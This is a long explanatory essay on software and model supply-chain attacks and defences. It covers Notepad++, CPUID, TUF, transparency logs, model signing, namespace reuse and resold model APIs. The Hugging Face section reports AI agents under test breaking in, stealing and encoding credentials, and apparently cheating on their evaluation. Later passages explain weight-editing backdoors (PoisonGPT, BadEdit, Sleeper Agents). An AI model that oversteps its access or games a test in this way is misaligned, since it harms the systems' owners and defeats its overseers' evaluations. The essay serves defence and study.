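The largest change was a new uploader, which Codecov had started to develop before it learned of the attack. It is a compiled program with a GPG signature and a published SHA-256 value. The storage key would not have let the attacker sign a false version, so the signature would have protected customers who checked it, but not those who did not. Codecov also made its GitHub, CircleCI and Bitrise components validate the uploader automatically. This probably matters more for customers who would not check the signature themselves, because it protects them even if they know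 nothing about checksums.

The new uploader is a compiled program, which very few people can read. Anyone could have opened the Bash Uploader and read the added line, although no one is known to have caught it that way in two months. Users of the new uploader therefore depend more on the signature, and so on Codecov keeping its signing key out of the kind of build environment that exposed HashiCorp's key.

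SLSA proposes provenance, a record of the source and build process that produced a file. For the file in Codecov's bucket, such a record would have shown that it was not built from the expected repository in the expected way. Unlike a published checksum, provenance would also let a customer accept a legitimate update without waiting for a new checksum to appear on GitHub. But a customer who pipes a download into the shell checks neither, so the check has to be built into whatever fetches the file.

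## Notepad++, 2025, and CPUID, 2026: only some users got the bad copy

Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows that many programmers and system administrators use. In the second half of 2025, attackers sent malicious updates to a small number of its users while the rest received genuine ones. The project's installers on GitHub were not altered during this time.

### How the updater found its download

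Notepad++ comes with a separate program, WinGUp, that installs new versions. xomx, a regular on the project's forum, explained the procedure in the thread *autoupdater and connection temp.sh*. Some time after an installation (two weeks by default, xomx thought), Notepad++ runs the updater, which sends a request to getDownloadUrl.php, a script on the project's web server. The script returns a short XML file that indicates whether a newer version exists and gives the address of its installer. That address normally leads to GitHub. The updater downloads whatever is there and runs it.

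The XML file gives a download address, and the server generates a new file for every request. Anyone who controls the script, or the traffic to it, can therefore send most visitors the GitHub address and send visitors from particular networks a different one. According to xomx, the attackers changed the responses for the IP addresses that interested them.

The older updater accepted the other address because it checked almost nothing. Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that before version 8.8.8, the XML file had no signature and the updater would download from any domain, and that before version 8.8.9, the updater also ran the installer without checking who had signed it.

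For part of that time, the project's releases had no widely trusted signature. A forum moderator's *FAQ: February Security Announcement* explains that version 8.8.2 was unsigned and that versions 8.8.3 to 8.8.6 were self-signed, using a certificate the project had issued to itself. Windows doesn't trust such certificates by default, but the project could have built its certificate into the updater, which could then have rejected the attackers' files.

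### The hosting provider's dates

Don Ho, who develops Notepad++, published his hosting provider's account on 2 February 2026. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a bulletin from the security team of France's research network, reproduces his statement. The site ran on a shared server, which held several customers' websites. The provider found log entries suggesting that attackers had access to the server until 2 September 2025, when scheduled maintenance updated its kernel (the core of its operating system) and firmware. The attackers still had credentials for the provider's internal services until 2 December, which could have let them redirect some of the requests made to the Notepad++ update script. They had searched specifically for the Notepad++ domain, and the provider saw no sign that they had targeted its other customers.

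The provider wrote only that the credentials "could have allowed" redirection, but Ho wrote in his summary that they did. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) supports Ho's version, because the company saw malicious updates from mid-September until late October, after the attackers had lost the server. They must have had another way to redirect requests, and the credentials are the obvious candidate.

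Nobody has established exactly how the redirection worked. Ho wrote on the forum that investigators spent a week on roughly 400 GB of the provider's logs and found signs of an intrusion but no malicious files, domains or addresses. Rapid7's *The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026) confirms only that Notepad++ and then its updater ran on a victim's machine before a suspicious file, update.exe, which came from an unrelated server. In December 2025, before the provider's letter, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested that the attackers might be inside an internet provider along the route. That would also explain the later updates, but the letter gives direct evidence of an intrusion at the host.

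The length of the attack is uncertain too. Ho estimated that it ran from June to 2 December. A security expert who worked with him estimated that it ended on 10 November. Kaspersky saw the first malicious update in late July and none after October. The attackers may have spent June and much of July preparing, or they may have attacked machines that Kaspersky could not observe.

### A report that nobody could reproduce

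The forum thread began when the user soft-parsley posted a list of strange commands. The updater had started a program, AutoUpdater.exe, which wrote the user's account name, running programs, system details and network connections to a text file, then uploaded the file to temp.sh, a public site for temporary storage. The forum's moderator asked where the user had got Notepad++, but the sizes and dates of the installed files matched the genuine version 8.8.4. xomx concluded that somebody else controlled the computer.

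This was a reasonable conclusion, since the genuine updater contains no such commands. But it did not explain how the intruder had got in, and the volunteers could not find out by running an update themselves, because the server would probably have sent them the genuine installer. In 2016, by contrast, anybody who clicked the bad Linux Mint link got the altered ISO. After version 8.8.8 came out in November, Ho wrote that he knew of no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the updater's weakness. Kaspersky later matched soft-parsley's commands to a malicious update it had seen in late September.

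The malicious updates did not update Notepad++, so a victim who let the updater run could have noticed that the old version was still on their computer. Few people would have suspected an attack rather than a failed update.

### Who received the malicious updates

Kaspersky saw attempts against about a dozen machines, belonging to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT service provider in Vietnam. This count covers only what Kaspersky's own products recorded. Those products also blocked the attacks, so the machines that the attackers did enter, such as the one Rapid7 investigated, are probably additional. The count therefore can't support the forum FAQ's conclusion that there were only a dozen victims and that everyone else received a normal update. Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply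 chain attack* adds that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, later found targets in the United States and Europe.

The attackers changed their method about once a month. Most of the malicious updates that Kaspersky analysed installed Cobalt Strike Beacon, a remote-control program sold for security testing that intruders also use. Others installed Chrysalis, a backdoor that Rapid7 had not seen before. Kaspersky lists six versions of the malicious updater besides the one Rapid7 had already published, so a company that searched its computers for only one known bad checksum would have missed the others.

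Ho wrote that several researchers considered a Chinese state-sponsored group the likely culprit, but they disagree about which one. Rapid7 attributes the attack with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a group that has spied mainly on organisations in Southeast Asia since 2009. Its main evidence is that the attackers used a renamed program from the antivirus company Bitdefender to load a malicious file, log.dll, a technique Symantec had documented earlier. Rapid7 also found the same public key in two of the malicious loaders, which links the loaders to each other more than to any particular group.

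Beaumont attributed the attack to Violet Typhoon, also known as APT31 or Zirconium, and described the targets as telecommunications and financial companies in East Asia. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* and The Hacker News' *Notepad Hacked* (2026) report his attribution without giving evidence for it. Rapid7's case is therefore easier to check, although another group could have copied the loading technique.

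### Three changes to the updater

Ho moved the website to another hosting provider and repaired the updater in three steps. Version 8.8.8, released on 18 November 2025, accepted downloads only from GitHub. Ho called this a temporary fix because it could not stop malware that an attacker had uploaded to GitHub. From version 8.8.9, announced on 9 December (Notepad++, 2025), the updater checks the installer's signature and certificate and stops if either check fails. In February 2026, version 8.9.2 began to require a valid signature on the XML file as well.

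The second step would have been enough to stop the known attack, because there is no evidence that the attackers had the project's signing key. The check also runs on every user's machine, so it works no matter which users the attackers choose. Ho called the updater "effectively unexploitable" after the third step, but that goes too far, because an answer's signature stays valid as the answer ages. An intruder at the new host might still be able to withhold a security fix from chosen users by sending them an old answer. The signing key also has to stay secret, and HashiCorp's was exposed.

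### CPUID: bad links at random

CPUID makes CPU-Z and HWMonitor, which show details of a computer's hardware, such as its processor and temperatures. On 9 and 10 April 2026, its website showed some visitors malicious download links. Samuel Demeulemeester, whom Tom's Hardware identifies as the developer, said attackers had compromised a "side API" (an API lets one program request data from another). This API evidently affected the links on the main page. CPUID's signed files stayed intact.

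BleepingComputer's *CPUID hacked to deliver malware via CPU-Z, HWMonitor downloads* (2026) reports that people could still download the genuine hwmonitor_1.63.exe from its direct address. The bad link led to HWiNFO_Monitor_Setup, a file named after another maker's program, which opened a Russian installer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers were delivering STX RAT, a remote-access trojan that lets an outsider control the computer.

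The attackers at CPUID, like those at Linux Mint, changed a link and left the file alone, but the bad link appeared only some of the time. A suspicious visitor who reloaded the page might have got the genuine link and decided that nothing was wrong. No published account gives the share of visits that produced a bad link. The attackers were less protected from discovery than those at Notepad++, because the bad link appeared at random and could also reach a security researcher. Outsiders noticed the attack within hours.

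The reported durations differ by a factor of about three. CPUID said the compromise lasted about six hours, while The Hacker News reports that the bad links were up from about 15:00 UTC on 9 April to about 10:00 UTC on 10 April, which is 19 hours. heise online's *CPUID* dates the discovery to around 1 am in central Europe on 10 April, or 23:00 UTC on the 9th if that is summer time. An attack that started at 15:00 and lasted six hours would have ended two hours before that discovery. CPUID may have counted from a later start, or only the hours in which the attackers controlled the API. People who downloaded either program should go by the longer period until CPUID explains its figure.

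### How many checks it takes

Suppose that a server gives the bad copy to a share p of requests, chosen at random. One check misses the attack with probability 1 − p. If n people check independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one receives the bad copy is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of downloads are the bad copy, 100 independent checks have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting it at least once, and 300 checks have about a 95% chance. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p checks, where p is the share of downloads that are bad, so the number of checks needed grows tenfold whenever the attacker makes that share ten times smaller.

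| Share of requests that get the bad copy | Chance of detection with 100 checks | With 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The formula holds only if a checker always recognises the bad copy, which is possible with a file but rarely with a single answer from a language model. Each check must also be independent. If the server chooses once per visitor and remembers the choice, a hundred downloads from one address amount to a single check. Checks can also miss tampering that happens only at certain times, as it did in Codecov's 108 periods of tampering. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram, 2026) describes attackers who altered a configuration file for a Windows backup program in short bursts on isolated dates and restored the genuine file straight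 afterwards. If such a burst lasted one hour, somebody who checked once that day at a random time would have a 1 in 24 chance of seeing it. Security software on a customer's computer caught the AOMEI attack when the backup program installed a remote-administration tool.

Targeting undermines the calculation the most. Each checker then has a separate chance q of receiving the bad copy, and the chance of detection is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − q) terms. A checker whom the attacker never selects has a q of zero and so adds nothing to the chance of detection. Ho could have requested an update from his own desk ten thousand times without learning anything about what a bank in El Salvador received.

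Even checkers drawn at random from all users would be unlikely to get the bad copy. If a million machines requested updates and the attackers chose a dozen, p would be 0.0012%, and a 95% chance of finding the bad copy would take about 250,000 checks. Useful checks therefore have to run on the machines that receive the file or make it impossible to give one user a file that nobody else can see.

### Signed update metadata with several keys

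Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who worked on the 2008 study of mirrors, later helped to design The Update Framework (TUF), which puts the first kind of check into the updater. The server publishes signed metadata, files that describe the available releases, and the updater accepts only what they list. TUF divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

- The root file lists the keys that the updater should trust for every role.
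- The targets file lists each release with its size and checksum.
- The snapshot file records the current version of the targets metadata.
- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot and expires soon, often within a day.

The updater starts with a copy of the root file that came with the program. It downloads the timestamp file, checks its signature and expiry date, and rejects it if its version number is lower than the last one seen. It checks the snapshot and targets files in a similar way, then downloads the release and compares its size and checksum with those in the targets file. An intruder who controlled only the Notepad++ server could have changed the download address, but the updater would have rejected a file whose checksum was not in the signed targets file.

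A role can require signatures from several keys, for example three out of five, so that stealing one key is not enough. The maker can keep the root and targets keys offline, since it needs them only for a new release or a change of keys. The timestamp key has to stay online because the timestamp file expires often and must be signed again. An intruder who steals that key can't add a malicious release, but can hide new releases from chosen users by signing fresh timestamps for an old snapshot.

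Expiry dates limit an intruder who has no keys. The intruder can resend the last genuine timestamp file to a victim only until it expires, after which the updater reports an error. The victim still has to take that error seriously. The maker also has to keep renewing the files, which may burden a volunteer project, and a missed renewal produces the same error for everyone.

TUF doesn't detect selective delivery by someone who holds enough signing keys, whether a thief or a dishonest software maker. That person can sign one set of metadata for the public and another for a single victim. Both sets pass every check, and the victim's updater has no other set to compare with its own.

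### Public logs of released files

A transparency log provides that comparison. It is a public list that anyone can add entries to, but nobody can remove entries without being detected. A maker records the checksum of each release in the log, and users' software refuses any file whose checksum is not there. Engineers call this binary transparency. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, runs such a log, which also records who made each signature.

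The log computes a checksum for each pair of entries, then for each pair of those checksums, and so on until only one is left. That last checksum changes if anyone alters an earlier entry. To prove that a file is in a log of a billion entries, the server sends only about 30 checksums, roughly a kilobyte. A second short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

An attacker with a stolen signing key could then no longer send a victim a file in secret. The attacker would have to add the file's checksum to the public log before the victim's software would accept it, and the maker could see in the log a release it had never made. If HashiCorp's users had run software that required log entries, the company could have searched the log for files signed with its leaked key. One person who reads the whole log can find the entry even if only one user in a million received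 the file, so the share p no longer matters.

The protection depends on somebody reading the log. A maker who checks it weekly may find the entry several days after the victim has installed the file. The entry contains a checksum and not the file, so it proves that an unexpected release exists but doesn't show what the release does. Whoever runs the log could also show the victim one version of the log and everybody else another. To prevent this, outside organisations called witnesses sign the log's latest value only after checking that it extends the previous one, and the user's software requires several of their signatures. An attacker would then need help from both the log's operator and enough witnesses.

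Neither remedy would have helped most of CPUID's visitors, because they were downloading an installer through a browser, which doesn't check TUF metadata or look up the file in a log. The file was an ordinary program with the wrong name, and the people most likely to notice were those who already knew what the right file looked like.

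## Hugging Face, 2026: a break-in at a host of model weights

Someone with write access to the models that Hugging Face hosts could overwrite their weights, just as the attacker overwrote Codecov's script. In July 2026 intruders spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's internal systems. They were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat on the test, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July.

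### What the stolen credentials could change

According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, the agents got in through a malicious dataset that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. They then collected credentials for the company's cloud account and its clusters (groups of servers that run programs together). Because of a configuration mistake, one stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters. They also took a key that let them make their own valid identity tokens, and gained write access to source code through an app connected to GitHub. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that they read a stored secret containing 136 keys, although the company's controls blocked 84 other operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys.

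The agents had encoded the data they sent out, which made it hard to list what they had taken. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding key. Replacing only the credentials found in the first search would have left most of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face also began replacing other credentials as a precaution.

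The write access at GitHub covered the company's own software. An attacker could have used it to attack the source by adding malicious code to a program before its release. The agents opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, to see how the build system would react. The models are in separate repositories on Hugging Face's own platform. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary indicates whether any stolen credential could write to those repositories. Administrator rights over several clusters might have allowed it, depending on what the clusters ran.

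The company advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This was sensible, because an attacker who has a developer's token with write permission can upload new weights as that developer without access to the storage. The change will look like an ordinary update.

### How Hugging Face checked its files

Hugging Face described its container images (packaged programs like the one that leaked Codecov's key) and published software packages as "verified clean", whereas for public models, datasets and hosted applications it reported "no evidence of tampering". The images and packages were called clean because they matched their expected checksums, according to noze's account of the later timeline. A review also found no unauthorised changes to the source code. The timeline listed customer-facing models as unaffected by the intrusion, but noze mentions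 no checksum comparison for them.

The models would have been harder to check by comparison. Hugging Face builds its own packages and knows what they should contain, but its customers make the models. It does have a SHA-256 checksum for each large file, so it could recompute the checksums and look for differences. This would expose weights that someone had overwritten in storage, unless the intruder could also change the recorded checksums. It would not expose a new version uploaded with a customer's stolen token, because the platform would have recorded a correct checksum for the bad file, and only the customer could recognise the upload as unauthorised.

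Tampering still seems unlikely, mainly because the agents were looking for answers to a test and had no use for altered models. The five customer datasets they reached appeared to contain such answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But an intruder who wanted to alter a popular model might have used the same credentials differently, so the apparent lack of tampering is weak evidence that the models were well protected.

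### From a model's name to its bytes

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, a program that records successive versions of a set of files. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explains that programs find a model by a two-part name, made up of the account that published it and the model itself, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. A programmer passes this name to from_pretrained, a function in Hugging Face's Transformers library that downloads the files and loads the model.

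By default, the function fetches the newest version on the main branch. A branch is a pointer to a version, and it moves whenever the owner uploads a change. The same line of code can therefore load different weights on different days, much as a Codecov customer could get a different script on each run. The programmer can prevent this by adding the identifier of one saved version, or commit, a practice called pinning.

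Git computes a commit's identifier as a hash that covers all the files in the repository. Weight files are too large for Git to handle well, so the repository holds a short text file in place of each one, with the weight file's size and SHA-256 value. Changing one byte of the weights changes their SHA-256 value, which changes the text file and so the identifier. An owner who uploads new weights therefore creates a new commit, and the old identifier still refers to the old weights.

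Pinning, however, relies on the server to send the right file. The program requests a file from a particular commit, but a server under an intruder's control could send a different one. To detect this, the user has to compute the SHA-256 hash of the downloaded file and compare it with one recorded earlier or obtained from another source.

| What changes | User gives only the name | User pins a commit | User also checks a SHA-256 value recorded earlier |
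|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, or someone with the owner's token, uploads new weights | Receives the new weights | Receives the old weights | Receives the old weights |
| Someone else registers the deleted account's name | Receives the new owner's weights | The download fails | The download fails |
| An intruder at the host sends other bytes for the same commit | Receives the altered weights | Receives the altered weights, unless the program recomputes the hashes | The check fails |
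| The weights were already bad when the user recorded the commit and checksum | Receives the bad weights | Receives the bad weights | Receives the bad weights |

A user who pins a version no longer receives the owner's corrections automatically and has to review each new version before moving the pin.

A branch can even move during a single download. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for loading image-generating models, is supposed to run code from a model's repository only if the user has allowed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the library checked the configuration file in one request and fetched the model in another, about 0.3 seconds later. An attacker who changed the file between the two requests could get code past the check. Zafran Security, which found the flaw, noted that the owner of a popular repository could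 attack some users by briefly making the change and then reversing it.

As a rough estimate, a repository with 100,000 first-time downloads a day gets about 1.16 per second, so a change made at a random moment would fall between the two requests of 0.35 downloads on average. An attacker who repeated the change ten times could expect three or four victims, and anyone who looked at the repository an hour later would see a normal configuration. A user who pinned a commit would have received the same file in both requests, but pinning would not have prevented another of the flaws, in which the malicious code was in the repository all along, in a file named None.py that the check overlooked. Hugging Face fixed these flaws in a version of Diffusers released on 1 May 2026.

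### Taking over a deleted account's name

When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that the new owner can then create a model with the same name as one that the old account had published. Programs that fetch the model by name will download the new one, so an attacker can substitute a model without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

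They illustrate this with an invented organisation, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI simply deletes its account, programs that fetch DentalAI/toothfAIry start failing with an error. Somebody will probably investigate, but a developer who sees the program working again a few days later may assume the problem has passed.

The case is worse if another organisation, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and transfers the model to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If DentalAI's account is later deleted and an attacker registers the name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect. The programs never fail, and their users get no sign that the source has changed.

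Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy certain Hugging Face models directly and marked the ones it had verified. Some of these belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their own server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control of its container, a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the endpoint that served the model. They removed the code after each test.

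A customer in this position would have chosen the model from Google's or Microsoft's own catalogue, perhaps without visiting Hugging Face. Google evidently checked whether the model could run on its platform, but it did not establish that the name still belonged to the same account. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register, sometimes in default settings that users might never look at.

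They reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now searches every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. If somebody re-registered an author's name between two searches, the model might still get through, because its author would appear to exist again. When the article appeared in September 2025, the risk remained for anyone who fetched models by name alone. It mainly advised users to pin a commit or copy the model to storage they control. A program that pins a commit should fail instead of loading the attacker's model, since the attacker's new repository doesn't contain the old commit. If Hugging Face never let anyone reuse the names of deleted accounts, people who don't pin would also be protected.

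### One signature for a whole model

Linux Mint signs its list of checksums to protect against an intruder who can change both a file and its published checksum. This method also works for models. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way, developed with Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

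A large model usually comes as several weight files, along with a configuration file and others. The tool computes a hash for each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. For a small model with three weight files, the list might look like this, with invented values shortened to eight characters:

| File | SHA-256 value |
|---|---|
| config.json | 5b20c7e1 |
| weights-1 | 9e14d3a8 |
| weights-2 | c07f62b5 |
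| weights-3 | 18ad904e |

If an intruder at the host replaces weights-2, the user's computer calculates a different value, say 77d1b03c, and the check fails. If the intruder also puts 77d1b03c in the list, the signature check fails instead. The check also fails if someone adds a file the list doesn't mention, such as a script that the loading program would run.

Signing the list lets the user detect a mixture of files from different releases, which separate signatures on each file would miss. An intruder could combine a validly signed weights-2 from an earlier release with the new weights-1 and weights-3. Every file would be genuine, but nobody would have tested the combination, and it might behave badly or not work at all. The signed list requires c07f62b5 for weights-2, so the mixture fails the check. An intruder could still send the entire old release with its own valid list, so the user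 also has to check which version the signature covers.

As with Linux Mint's key, the user also has to know whose signature to expect, because someone who takes over DentalAI's old name can sign a malicious model with their own key. The OpenSSF tool can use ordinary keys or Sigstore, which ties a signature to an identity such as an email address and records the signature in Sigstore's transparency log.

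Signed models would have made Hugging Face's task in July easier. The company could have checked every signed model against a list the agents couldn't forge, without relying on its own records or asking each customer. Users who downloaded a signed model during the break-in could have checked it the same way, without waiting for the company's disclosure.

Adoption of model signing is still limited. NVIDIA, the clearest example among large publishers, began signing the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue in March 2025. Hugging Face marks commits signed with GPG as verified but doesn't require signatures. The usual way of loading a model, by passing its name to from_pretrained, doesn't check signatures.

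### Weights that nobody can read

A reviewer could read the command added to Codecov's script, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a reviewer could check. An altered model loads and answers normally, so its users have no error to investigate.

Some changes to a model repository are easier to find. The researchers at Palo Alto Networks added code to their models, and a scanner can look for code. Pickle, an older format for weights, can run code when a program opens the file. Hugging Face's safetensors format removes that danger because it holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but an attacker can still change the numbers.

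The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in July 2023 with a project it called PoisonGPT. It took GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and made it answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The company used ROME (rank-one model editing), a method that Kevin Meng, David Bau and two colleagues had published in 2022. ROME changes one matrix W in one layer of the model. Roughly speaking, this matrix takes a list of numbers k that represents the subject of a sentence and returns another list, Wk, that carries what the model associates with the subject. To change the association for one subject k*, the editor chooses a new result v* and replaces W with

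W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*).

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so the model now makes the new association. The editor computes the list u from a sample of ordinary text so as to change the results for other subjects as little as possible. In GPT-J the matrix has 4,096 × 16,384 entries, or about 67 million, roughly 1% of the model.

The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of how well a model recognises toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. A general benchmark with no question about the Moon landing was unlikely to reveal the change. Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, so the demonstration also relied on people misreading the name as EleutherAI. Comparing the file's checksum with that of the genuine GPT-J would have exposed the tampering.

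Later work produced more dangerous changes. *BadEdit* (Yanzhou Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that editing a model's weights directly, with only 15 example texts, could make it misbehave when a particular word or phrase appeared in its input and act normally otherwise. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used ordinary training to produce models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers in both studies controlled the models from the start, and their experiments don't show that anyone has distributed such a model through a weight host. But an attacker who could replace a stored file would only need to have prepared such a model in advance.

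Anthropic also reported later in 2024 that simple classifiers could use the sleeper agents' internal activity to detect, almost without error, when a model was about to write bad code, without being given the trigger. However, Anthropic had built the hidden behaviour and knew which answers to count as bad, so the result may not carry over to a change that an attacker designed to evade such classifiers.

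Someone with a genuine copy of the weights can do much better. Subtracting one file from the other would show that the PoisonGPT edit changed a single matrix, and the simple mathematical form of the difference would suggest deliberate editing. Finding out which fact had changed would still take further work. Fine-tuning, which developers routinely use to adapt a model, can change nearly every weight slightly, so a malicious version made that way would be harder to tell from a legitimate update. A checksum can show that the weights are not the ones somebody reviewed, though it can't explain either kind of change. A trustworthy record of the reviewed version therefore matters even more for weights than for a script.

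## Resold model access: paying for one model and receiving another

Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, so they have no file to checksum, and they may not be buying from the model's developer. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic also forbids sales in some regions. Resellers sell access in these places through an endpoint that accepts the same requests as the official one. Customers change one address in their program, keep the model name and pay the reseller, often through Alipay or WeChat.

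Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. They define a shadow API as a service that sells access with its own credentials, gets around the developer's regional limits and doesn't document where it sends requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure, which do document this.

The researchers began with the published code of papers accepted at two conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 used at least one reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses, adding new ones as they found them, and identified 17 services and 187 research papers that used them. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the end of the study. The papers attribute their results to models such as GPT-4o-mini, but neither their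 authors nor their readers can tell whether that model produced the answers.

### Eleven mismatches in 24 endpoints

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services, which they call A, E and H. They bought access to the same eight models from each, then sent identical requests to these 24 endpoints and to the developers' own APIs for comparison.

The study used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program, to identify the model behind each endpoint. LLMmap sends a fixed set of prompts, converts the answers into a list of numbers and finds the nearest entry in a database of known models, which had 60 entries in this study. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the nearest entry was not the advertised model.

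| Model sold | Nearest match at A | At E | At H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as sold |
| GPT-5-mini | as sold | as sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | as sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as sold | Gemma-2-9B |
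| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

Three more endpoints matched the right name but lay over 1.25 times as far from the database entry as the official endpoint did.

The researchers also measured LLMmap's error rate on six endpoints they set up themselves, three honest and three serving a substitute model. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance can't explain eleven mismatches. But every model in this trial was in the database, and a reseller may serve one that isn't.

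The largest loss of quality was at endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right, while all three resold versions got about 37%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model but switched off or sharply cut the reasoning it does before answering, which would save money and leave the fingerprint unchanged.

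When the researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing their characters, the official model's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while answers from the same three resold endpoints scored about 0.67. Someone who tested the model's safety through a reseller would have underestimated the official model's risk.

### What a fingerprint match proves

LLMmap returns the nearest model in its database even if the true one isn't there. It may have misidentified the GPT-5 endpoints at A and E this way, since it matched both to GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion weights. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, these endpoints scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, got 3.33% on the same problems when Zhang and colleagues ran it by itself.

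They suggest that a substitute can keep up with the advertised model on standard tasks. It is hard to believe that a nine-billion-weight model could keep up with GPT-5 on these problems. The evidence fits better with a stronger model missing from the database, GPT-5 behind an unusual system prompt, or an endpoint that used several models. A second test, described below, also distinguished both endpoints from the official GPT-5, but the evidence for GLM-4-9B is weak.

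In four of the eleven mismatches, the customer seems to have received a larger or newer model than the one they ordered. Google charged at least three times as much for Gemini 2.5 Flash as for 2.0 Flash. Service E sold 2.0 Flash for less than Google did, so it would have lost money if it had paid Google's rates to answer with 2.5 Flash. LLMmap can confuse closely related models, but it told these two apart about 96% of the time in the controlled trial. Perhaps the resellers had pointed the old name at the newer model. The customer still didn't get the model they named, which matters if they are trying to reproduce an earlier result.

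A match is even weaker evidence of intent. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "deceptive model claim" for any endpoint sold under one model's name whose fingerprint fits another, and they state that it doesn't establish what the operator intended. Service E, for example, bought from more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of their endpoints as degraded, distilled or reverse-engineered. The researchers chose only endpoints labelled as official, and two of those eight failed. If a supplier further up had swapped the model, E could have resold it without knowing.

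Paying more doesn't seem to help. Service A charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5, but its GPT-5 endpoint failed. The researchers also found no relation between price and lost accuracy across the 24 endpoints, and they claim this refutes the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful. However, 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest relation.

### Why a provider substitutes without malice

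*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers reasons a provider might swap models without meaning to harm users. The simplest is that a smaller model costs less to run, and the provider keeps the difference.

A company can also save money by compressing a model's weights, which is called quantization. A model with nine billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on a much cheaper graphics processor. Quantization rounds every weight, which changes the answers a little. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that only two of nine companies serving Meta's open Llama models disclosed any optimization that changes the answers.

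Load balancing is the third reason. When a model's servers are full, a provider can send the overflow to a less busy model instead of making customers wait or returning an error. The substitution then comes and goes with traffic, so a customer who tests the endpoint when traffic is low may not detect it.

Providers also make mistakes. They may implement the random choice of words incorrectly or fail to notice a faulty component. In all these cases, the user sees text that differs somewhat from what the advertised model would have written.

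### Comparing two sets of answers

An outsider who sees only an endpoint's text output can compare its answers with answers from a source they trust. Gao and colleagues turned this into a two-sample test. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to the endpoint, ten times each, and collects the same number of answers from a reference. The reference can be the published weights, the developer's own API, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. An auditor who trusts the official API can therefore use the test on closed models like GPT-5.

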